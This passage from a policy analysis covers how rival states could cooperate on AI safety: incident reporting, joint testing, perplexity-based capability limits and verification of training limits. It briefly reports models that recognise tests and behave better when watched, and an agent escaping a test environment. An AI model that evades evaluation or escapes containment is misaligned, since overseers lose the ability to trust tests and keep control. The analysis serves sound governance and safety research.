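| G20 | Yes | None | About a year per summit | From members, especially Britain in 2027 | None |
| Council of Europe convention | The US has signed; China cannot yet | Binding once in force | Seven years so far | Little on frontier models | Review by the parties |
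| World AI Cooperation Organization | China only | A founding treaty, with no known safety rules | One year from proposal to signature | Unproven | None announced |

The US–China channel is the best choice for a quick incident hotline. It already exists on paper, it connects the governments of nearly all frontier developers, and either government could send a warning without a vote. A G20 hotline would reach more countries, but each government would have to trust 18 others with details of an unrepaired flaw. The US–China channel would be more useful if both governments also agreed to alert any country where the faulty model was in use.

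The G20 under British leadership is well suited to developing common tests. Britain has the technical skill that testing requires, and the G20, unlike the G7, includes the rival states that would need to accept the tests. Britain could use the ministers' wording in support of measurement science, which every participant in Chapel Hill has already accepted. National institutes could run a British test, a Chinese test and an American test on the same model and compare the results before governments debated a pass mark. If one member blocked the work, Britain could take it to the Geneva summit, where willing governments could go ahead without unanimity.

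A binding limit on training would have to come from the US–China dialogue, because it would need both governments' consent and no other forum can secure that. If they put the limit in a treaty, the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. An executive agreement would avoid that vote, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Either text could put the limit in an annex that the two governments revise as developers learn to train models with less compute. They could then ask the Security Council to extend the limit to countries that might host a banned training run, though Britain, France or Russia could veto this. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed any such limit.

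## Choosing subjects on which rivals can agree

Rival governments will find it much easier to cooperate on some AI safety subjects than on others. Incident reporting and shared safety procedures look the most promising, because each side can benefit while telling the other little. A limit on how capable AI may become could prevent more severe harm, but it would demand the most from the United States and China. The companies discussing such a limit also disagree about how to measure capability.

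### Three questions about any proposed subject

A government can judge a proposed subject by asking:

- Would each side gain, by its own standards?
- Would cooperation reveal secrets or make a rival stronger?
- Could a modest version start soon?

One case from the Cold War does well on all three. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Washington could also share the designs without a treaty.

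Large joint projects tend to do worse on the last question. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor jointly funded by rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. An AI safety project delayed that long would be designed for models no longer in use.

Most subjects pass in one form and fail in another:

| Subject | Does each side gain? | Risk to secrets or of helping a rival | Modest version |
|---|---|---|---|
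| Incident reporting | Yes | Low, if reports leave out unrepaired flaws | A shared definition and severity scale |
| Common testing methods | Yes | Low for reliability tests, high for weapons tests | Several institutes test the same open model |
| Criminal and terrorist misuse | Yes | Lower for biology than for hacking | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Human control of critical systems | Yes, though much of the gain is domestic | Low for a promise, high for military checks | Drills in which operators switch the AI off |
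| Limits on capability or self-improvement | Only if both leading powers comply | High | Developers publish comparable measurements |
| Capacity building | Yes, but suppliers compete for influence | Low for courses, higher for chips | Training for testers |

### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and 21 co-authors, all at Western universities and research groups, considered four risks of working with a rival on technical AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The researchers judged how serious each risk was in four areas.

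The paper "In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" found verification research and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually confirms a claim that someone has already made, such as how much compute a training run used, so it need not reveal much else. Protocols are mostly written records of what everyone already knows. But a computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are sensitive because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks.

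Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. They also describe some risky work within the safer subjects, such as chip counts, which may let an inspector learn about a data centre's security. Some work within the riskier subjects is safer, because a joint test for false or biased answers reveals little. The study is therefore more useful for dividing a subject into safer and riskier parts than for ranking whole subjects.

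American and Chinese researchers already work together a fair amount. China has been the largest foreign collaborator of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

### What Chinese and Western scientists agree on

Scientists have also tried to agree on what to study. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft research agenda. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the draft combined the International AI Safety Report with agendas from developers, academics and government institutes. The organisers revised it after several rounds of comments, keeping the points of broad agreement.

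*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) updated the agenda after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from India's IT ministry and the Emirati company G42, but no contributor listed an employer from Russia, Brazil or South Africa.

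The 2025 agenda covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version added society's resilience to failures and misuse, because failures and misuse had both grown. The contributors also identified "areas of mutual interest", where a developer loses little by sharing. They drew a comparison with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. Their examples for AI include risk thresholds, some verification methods and standards for managing risk.

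This agenda overlaps with what Bucknall and colleagues found, but the two are not independent, because Bucknall, Mindermann, Bengio and Fazl Barez of Oxford worked on both. Agreeing on what to study is also much easier than agreeing on what to give up, and a Huawei researcher cannot make promises for the Chinese government. The agenda is good evidence that engineers on both sides would know what to do if their governments let them cooperate.

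A smaller series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists, who publish joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice later that year, they recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. The statements show that a red line on self-improvement isn't a purely Western idea, though the participants chose to attend and may not be representative of Chinese or Western scientists.

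### Incident reporting

Both sides gain from incident reporting because the same fault can appear in models from different developers. If a Chinese company found that its agents could get out of a common type of test environment, an American company using the same software would want to know.

The risk of revealing secrets depends on what an incident report contains. A government could say how serious an incident was, what kind of system it involved and whether it might happen elsewhere, while leaving out the details an attacker would need. Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition of an incident could be the basis for national reporting systems that work together. Governments would also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, and to whom. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss accidents that companies keep to themselves.

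In a modest version, American and Chinese officials could separately classify the same ten published accidents and compare the results. If they disagreed about whether a brief loss of control was serious, they would find out before an emergency. The exercise would reveal nothing new about either country's models, and it would help define what belongs in the incident channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to.

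Getting governments to report honestly is harder, because when one admits to a serious fault in its country's models, a rival may use the admission to discourage other countries from buying them. Governments could first share reports with each other confidentially, then publish a version after the developer has fixed the fault.

### Common tests and the network of AI institutes

Evaluations were one of the riskier areas in the Bucknall study, but governments already cooperate on them. The main forum is a network of AI institutes formed in November 2024. AISI, the British institute, lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five G7 states belong directly and the EU covers Germany and Italy, but no BRICS state is a member.

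The members first called their group the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. UK government officials said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Dropping the word "safety" probably also made the US government more comfortable with membership. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement.

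The network's practical work has been useful but fairly small. In a 2024 pilot, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download, with software from Britain and Singapore. They learned that seemingly minor differences in method could change the results. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. AISI (2026) reports that the members reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego on good practice in automated evaluations and met again in Seoul in 2026.

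The pilot's result is a good argument for including BRICS states. If close allies can get different scores from the same model, a Chinese and a British institute certainly could. They could avoid some differences by agreeing beforehand on the version of the model, the instructions it receives and what counts as success. Casper and colleagues recommend that evaluators record all three.

Indian, Chinese, Brazilian and British testers could start with one American and one Chinese open model. Because the models are open, no developer would have to give anyone special access. The testers could check how reliable the models are in Hindi or Portuguese and leave out weapons-related tests. India might be more willing to join such an exercise than to join the network, since a single test wouldn't commit it to a group led by G7 governments.

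The institutes also share a problem that none has solved. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, noticed this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not reliably show how well the model's real aims matched its developer's. A government that cannot trust tests of its own country's models has a strong interest in better methods, including those developed in other countries.

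### Criminal and terrorist misuse

Governments that distrust each other may still be worried about the same crimes. The United States and China, for example, have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Bucknall and colleagues cite this agreement as an example of rivals managing a shared cross-border risk.

Biology is probably the best place to start. The 2026 Singapore document warns that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and that users can consistently get around some models' safeguards. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons, so a promise to keep AI from helping people make them would not require any of the three to give up a weapon it admits to having.

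Sharing test results is more sensitive than making a joint promise. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and a detailed report of the results could serve as instructions for that task. Governments could agree on how to run such studies and exchange only the conclusions.

They could also cooperate outside AI by requiring companies that make DNA to order to check who is buying and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. If only G7 countries required this, a terrorist could order from a company elsewhere. Each country therefore gains from the others' participation, and none has to reveal anything about an AI model.

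Agreeing on hacking is harder, because governments do it too. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software may want to exploit it, and would be reluctant to warn a rival. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Governments could at least help the people who maintain such software to repair it faster. This would protect banks in both Brazil and Germany, though spies on both sides would lose some opportunities.

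Open models complicate any agreement on misuse. The Singapore Consensus estimated that they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A promise to test open models for dangerous abilities before release would help more than a promise to punish criminals afterwards, but it would especially affect Chinese developers, who release so many open models.

### Human control of critical systems

The US–China nuclear understanding of 2024 shows that rivals can promise to keep a decision under human control. The same promise would be less clear for a power grid. Automatic equipment already disconnects a damaged line in a fraction of a second, and waiting for a person's approval could cause a blackout.

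A more sensible promise would be that operators can see what an AI system is doing, interrupt it and run the service without it. Casper and colleagues propose ten principles for managing AI agents that include several ideas of this kind, such as giving an agent only the access it needs. For each principle, they set out the relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, which governments could build on. They also warn that methods for managing many agents at once are still immature.

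A country that keeps control of its civilian systems gets much of the benefit itself. India, for example, has good reason to keep control of its power grid whatever China does. An agreement mainly adds shared experience, and perhaps some reassurance that a failure was an accident. Countries could hold yearly drills in which a hospital or power company works without its AI, then exchange the general lessons while keeping maps of their networks secret.

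The international benefit is greater for military systems because a mistake could start a war, but checking a promise would require access to some of a state's most secret equipment. Governments can reasonably make such promises before they can check them, provided they don't rely on them too much.

### Limits on AI capability

Leading American developers have started to discuss limits on their own models. OpenAI asked in June 2026 for "coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The request was somewhat awkward because the company also said in the same post that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher.

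On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

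Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules. They say OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. An agreement among companies would therefore probably need government support to last.

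#### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of writing. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the test text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If the probability rose to one in six, the perplexity would fall to 6. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

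In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques draw on intelligence that comes from this stage. He published OpenAI's scores and admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

#### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code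 and behave as assistants.

The measure would be unusually easy to game because a developer near the limit would want a bad score. It could leave out training data that resembled the test text and lose little ability at other tasks. A developer at the limit could also keep its pretrained model and do more reinforcement learning, which would improve the model without changing the official score.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress such a limit would not prevent. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% range: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, progress that now takes 12 months would take about 23 under a fixed limit (range: 16 to 34). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially if developers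 put all their effort into the methods that remained available.

A limit on perplexity might therefore slow AI down but wouldn't stop it at a known level. This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, combined loss with other measurements, which could include tests of a finished model's ability to hack or do research.

#### Would the United States and China accept a limit?

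A common limit affects the leader and the follower differently. Suppose the best American model reaches the limit six months before the best Chinese one. The American company would have to wait, while the Chinese company could continue until it caught up. Washington would give up its lead in return for Beijing giving up the chance to get ahead. Both could still prefer this to losing control of AI, but American officials who value the lead for its own sake would see it as a poor trade.

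The proposal also leaves out much of what a government would need to know. Constantin notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check on developers, or what would happen to those that broke the rules.

Publishing comparable scores would be a good start. OpenAI and Anthropic could measure their models on the same new text, and Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba could join them. Each company would give up some secrecy, but this would not slow it down. The exercise would also show whether American and Chinese developers were willing to share even this much before their governments tried to negotiate a limit.

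Limits on AI that improves itself are also hard to define. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but they already use AI in their research, so there is no obvious point at which self-improvement begins. Casper and colleagues recommend ways to measure how much AI research is automated, and secure systems for telling outside authorities when a developer's internal use of AI crosses a legal threshold. In a first agreement, governments could ask developers to report how much of their research AI does without human help. Governments could then use figures from several companies to discuss how much to allow.

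### Capacity building in exchange for safety

Capacity building is easy to start because most of it needs no agreement between rivals. A British institute can train Indonesian testers whether or not China approves. But capacity building can become another form of competition. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) observes that poorer countries are eager to use AI, and that the leading powers see commercial and geopolitical opportunities in helping them.

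That eagerness could support an exchange in which suppliers offer access and importing countries accept safety duties:

| Party | What it could give | What it could get |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Computing time, early access to defensive tools, notice before cutting off a model | Incident reports, better protection against chip smuggling |
| China | Computing time, training, warnings about faults in its models | Incident reports, more trust in its technology |
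| Other G7 members | Money, testing methods and staff | Test results they can compare with their own |
| Importing BRICS states | Incident reports, tests before public services use AI, oversight of large data centres | Reliable access and trained staff |

Access would give importing governments a reason to do work that mainly benefits others. Staff at an Ethiopian hospital, for example, have to write a fault report that may prevent an accident in Canada.

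Importing countries have little AI development to restrain, but their promises become more valuable if they host data centres large enough for a frontier training run. The United Arab Emirates could therefore bargain for more help than Ethiopia, even though Ethiopia needs it more. A fair programme would have to include some help that does not depend on bargaining power.

Competition between suppliers could also weaken the conditions. If Washington asked Indonesia to test AI before using it in hospitals and Beijing did not, Indonesia might choose the Chinese offer to avoid the work. American and Chinese officials could prevent this by agreeing on a short list of minimum conditions, such as incident reporting, while competing on price and quality.

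BRICS governments describe access to AI as a right, so they may object to attaching duties to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them some reason for caution. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, but many complain that the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm. An AI agreement would cause the same resentment if the United States and China demanded reports from everyone else and provided none about their own developers.

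Each side also needs some protection if the other stops cooperating. After the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, a health ministry would be unwise to accept permanent duties in return for access that the US government could end at short notice. Dividing the exchange into yearly instalments would reduce the risk. Indonesia might receive computing time and training for a year, report incidents over the same period, and then decide with the supplier whether to continue. Cheating in any one year would gain either side little, and both would lose the next instalment.

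## Checking that commitments are kept

Researchers in Toronto and Moscow already grade G7 and BRICS governments on how well they keep their summit promises. The grades for AI are high, but the AI promises graded most recently would not restrain a frontier developer. A limit on training would need much stronger checks. Some, such as satellite images, work now, while others, such as meters built into chips, are years away.

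### How researchers score summit promises

The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers at the University of Toronto, has published yearly compliance reports since 1996. Its analysts pick some of a summit's promises and search public sources for what each member did about them. For each promise, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. The analysts average the scores and turn the average, *S*, into a percentage with the formula 50 × (*S* + 1).

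The compliance percentage is based on the average of members' scores, not the share of promises kept. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave six members +1 and Japan and the United States 0 on a G7 promise to help small businesses adopt AI. The average is 0.75, or 88%, although a quarter of the members had only partly complied. If every member had only started work, the score would still have been 50%.

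A team at the Russian Presidential Academy in Moscow uses the same method for BRICS. It used to work with researchers in Toronto, but the two teams have worked separately since the 2023 round because of "legal uncertainties", according to *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025).

| Promise | Score |
|---|---|
| G7, Kananaskis 2025: all 20 promises assessed | 80% |
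| Close digital divides | 94% |
| Help small businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |
| BRICS, Kazan 2024: all eight promises assessed | 83% |
| Hold more dialogue on AI within BRICS | 100% |

G7 members have a long-run average score of 74% for keeping their digital and AI promises, including 97% for promises made in 2023 and 94% for those made in 2024. Scott, the G7 Research Group's legal director, ranks the United Kingdom first at 90% and Italy last at 51%. BRICS members averaged 76% on digital promises from 2011 to 2023, according to Ignatov and colleagues.

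### What the scores can and cannot show

The scores show which members did nothing and whether a group's compliance is falling. The G7's 80% for Kananaskis, for example, is well below its 92% for 2024 and 96% for 2023. Both teams accept corrections, so a government that disagrees with its score can point to evidence the analysts missed.

Compliance scores are a much weaker guide to whether a promise was worth making than to whether it was kept. In Kazan, BRICS leaders noted the need for more dialogue and encouraged exchanges on AI, a commitment that is easy to meet. Ignatov and colleagues gave full marks to all nine members they assessed. They counted one meeting of industry officials in March 2025 as evidence for at least six of them. Russia's other evidence was a programme of computing courses for schoolchildren and funding for AI research centres. South Africa's was an agreement with Nigeria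 and a tax agency's plan to use AI. Full marks were supposed to require action on risks such as malicious use, but it is difficult to see any in either country's entry.

There was better evidence that Brazil had kept its commitment, because its Senate approved a bill with stricter rules for high-risk AI. But the Senate would probably have voted on that bill even without the Kazan summit. The scoring method records what governments did after making a promise and cannot show whether the promise was the reason.

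BRICS' compliance score of 83%, against the G7's 80%, doesn't show that BRICS is more reliable, because different teams graded different promises. The Moscow academy, which trains Russian officials, also gave Russia and China the joint highest marks. The G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* does apply one standard to members of both groups, but its average of 70% covers the whole G20.

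The analysts also assess only a small sample of promises. G7 leaders made 70 digital promises at Kananaskis, just over two-thirds of them about AI, according to Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*. Of those AI promises, about 47 in total, the Toronto report assesses two specifically about AI, and neither is about safety. The analysts could use the same method to assess a safety promise if leaders made a specific one, such as publishing a definition of a serious AI incident by a certain date.

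### What a limit on training would require

At summits, governments usually promise public actions, so official websites and newspapers are decent evidence of whether they followed through. A promise to refrain from something is harder to check, because a government can break it in secret. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), checkers must confirm both that declared data centres run only what their owners say they run and that nobody is hiding a large data centre or a large collection of chips.

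*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The table draws on those ratings, on Baker and colleagues, and on some judgement about what a rival would learn.

| Method | What it detects | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of large data centres | Nothing alone, but gives checkers figures to test | Where the sites are and how big | Ready, if governments agree |
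| Chip tracking | Chips that disappear after leaving the factory | Who owns the chips and where they are | Registries soon; secure tracking hardware needs research |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Little from images; activity levels from power records | Ready for large sites |
| Inspections | False declarations about known sites | Layout, equipment and security | Ready for occasional visits |
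| Monitoring devices and chip meters | Banned training at known sites | Models and code, if the devices leak | Mostly years away |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Anything the employee knows | Ready, but success is uncertain |
| Tests by outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Testing methods and the model's weaknesses | In voluntary use |

### Declarations and chip tracking

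A government that declares 20,000 chips at a site with enough cooling for 80,000 would need to explain the difference. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters. Ansari takes this as evidence that officials can run a reporting system, but nobody tested whether companies would report honestly if they had something to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

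A registry of advanced chips would give inspectors a second set of figures. It would record each chip when it left the factory, and then its owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) argues that this would work better than searching for undeclared data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make these chips.

Inspectors could confirm a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. According to Ansari, a network of several dozen servers could cost less than $1 million over several years.

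Location data and a chip registry would both leave large gaps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) warns that the security of today's chips would probably not withstand a determined state, so it proposes using location data only as a supplement. A registry would miss chips sold before it began, and it would have to cover the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips, since one that covered only TSMC would reveal little about China's newest data centres.

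### Satellite images and power records

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The estimate relies on a single study, in which a classifier found every site in its sample above that size and missed every smaller one.

Larger AI sites are easier to spot, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Power records may not identify an AI data centre either, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. A foreign checker would also need the electricity company's help to see those records.

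The earlier limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents looks fairly easy to check by this standard, because a single site of that size would be about 50 times the minimum size satellites can detect. But the owner could split the work among smaller sites. If owners actively hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how many chips might be hidden altogether. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to account for most of the rest and leave about a million. If one state had all of these, which is unlikely, it could do about two banned runs. The problem would grow as governments lowered the limit towards sizes that satellites miss.

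### Inspections and monitoring devices

Ansari rates physical inspections as ready to use now, since inspectors need no new technology to count chips and read records. Inspections require a lot of staff and leave sites unwatched between visits, but inspectors see more than any satellite, including how well the owner guards the building.

Monitoring devices could track how AI chips are used. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which would record the data passing between chips, and sensors, which would measure power use. Inspectors could compare both with the work the owner had declared. Some of these devices could be fitted to existing data centres, but many have yet to be built or properly tested.

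*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic only at the link between a data centre and the outside world. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of what a declared site had done, but it would not help them find undeclared sites.

Meters inside the chips could count calculations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Even if chipmakers started now, the meters would not be widespread before 2032. Ansari finds more generally that the tools a treaty most needs are the least mature.

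### Whistleblowers and outside tests

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they can reveal things that cameras would miss, such as a second set of records. Baker and colleagues think the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people work on it. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 employees and 18% with 20. These figures are invented, and a government can reduce the chance of reporting by threatening people. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because states would only sign a strict agreement if many people were worried about AI. That seems more convincing for engineers in California than for those at a Chinese military laboratory. Interviews by inspectors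 would help a little if employees could speak without their managers knowing what they said.

Outside evaluators test what a model can do, not how much compute its developer used. AI institutes already run these tests, mostly by agreement with companies. But a developer could hand over a weaker model than the one it uses internally, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Secure areas inside chips could eventually solve the problem of substituted models by confirming that a particular model took a particular test, without revealing the model itself. According to Ansari, current versions do not work across many chips at once, which frontier models require.

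### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists mainly hope that states can check each other without giving up their secrets. As an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains, China could run an agreed program on its private records and show the United States only the result, with proof that it had used the right program and records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) propose building a data centre, verified by both sides, for such calculations and installing simple checking hardware in other data centres. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles.

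Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. They think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to catch a violation, so that one could fail without ruining the agreement. But they expect that states could get around the chip-based methods and the monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress.

Chinese and Western researchers are now working together on how to verify AI commitments. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues discussed how to turn general aims into claims that can be checked (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). They added that verification methods vary in maturity and need testing with governments and companies.

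In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is more sceptical and draws on the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Only underground tests needed inspectors, because instruments could not always tell them from earthquakes. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

Daley expects a similar dilemma with AI. Limiting a rival's access protects secrets but leaves more doubt about whether commitments are being kept. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because software that detects violations can also extract other information from the same data. Politicians who dislike the agreement can cite any remaining doubt as a reason to demand more access.

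Private calculation is a good answer to Daley for declared sites, but it doesn't help with a hidden data centre, which has no declared records to check. The size of the limit therefore matters a lot. A low limit would need tools that don't exist yet, but declarations, satellites and occasional visits could probably support a very high one within a few years. They could also support the more modest agreement Daley considers, in which both countries announce their largest training runs in advance and still go ahead with them.

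### When cheating pays

Verification does not have to catch every violation. It has to make cheating a bad bet.

Suppose a state that secretly violates a commitment gains *g* if it isn't detected and loses *L* if it is, and the chance of detection is *p*. Compared with complying, violating gains the state (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. The state does better by complying when this is negative, which happens when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*).

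If a state would gain 10 from cheating undetected and lose 30 if caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% to deter it. If the gain rises to 90 with the same loss, the chance has to exceed 75%. Four independent detection methods that each have a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have a 76% chance. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a state that hid a site from satellites would presumably also choose staff who were unlikely to report it.

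Believing that a small lead in AI decides everything has the same effect as raising *g*. It may also lower *L*, because a state that expected to dominate would worry less about later sanctions. If *L* fell to 10 while *g* was 90, the required chance of detection would be 90%. The same satellites and inspectors could therefore be enough to monitor a training run if both governments see AI as one industry among several, but not if they see it as a race with a single winner.

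Asked whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* cites his answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two states would both gain from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it. Better verification would help with that dilemma, but it would do little if one government thought it could win the AI race and preferred that to a shared pause.

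The model leaves out false alarms. If checkers wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time, and it suffers the same loss as a cheat, then with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30 the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 32.5%, because honest states now risk the loss too. The model also leaves out timing. Finding a banned training run after it has finished may be too late, since the state already has the AI model.

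The model is also built on the assumption that a violation benefits the state that commits it. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would put a lower value on *g*, and might comply even with weak checks. Evidence about the dangers of AI could therefore strengthen an agreement as much as better satellites would. Finally, the numbers are guesses, and compliance depends on each government's own estimates. Leaders who underestimate the chance of detection may cheat even when the checks are good.

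### Warning signs of a failing agreement

Vague terms are usually the earliest sign that a commitment will be hard to check, because they are visible as soon as governments announce the agreement. A useful test is whether two honest officials could disagree about whether the same event broke the promise. The Trump–Xi understanding on AI in major military actions does badly on this test. Vagueness makes violations harder to detect, even with excellent satellites and inspectors, because nobody can say what counts as a violation.

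The next warning sign is missing reports, which is already a problem with the revised Hiroshima questionnaire and the Seoul risk thresholds. When a government files no incident report, it may have had no incidents or may have hidden one. Members could help distinguish the two by requiring a signed statement every three months, even when there was nothing to report. A government that hid an accident would then have to lie, which is riskier than saying nothing.

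An agreement is also at risk if no named person or office is responsible for checking that it is kept. Volunteers in Toronto can find out whether a government funded a programme for small businesses, but they can't enter a data centre or demand a company's records. A checker needs a budget, staff who understand the technology and a right to ask questions. Governments should settle all three before the first dispute, when they don't yet know who will be embarrassed by the answers.

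The last sign is that nothing happens after a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say what should happen once a violation is detected, and governments mostly haven't either. The consequence could be fairly modest, such as suspending a year's computing time or publishing the checker's findings. But if there is no consequence, *L* is close to zero, and almost any gain makes cheating worthwhile, even for a state nearly certain to be caught.
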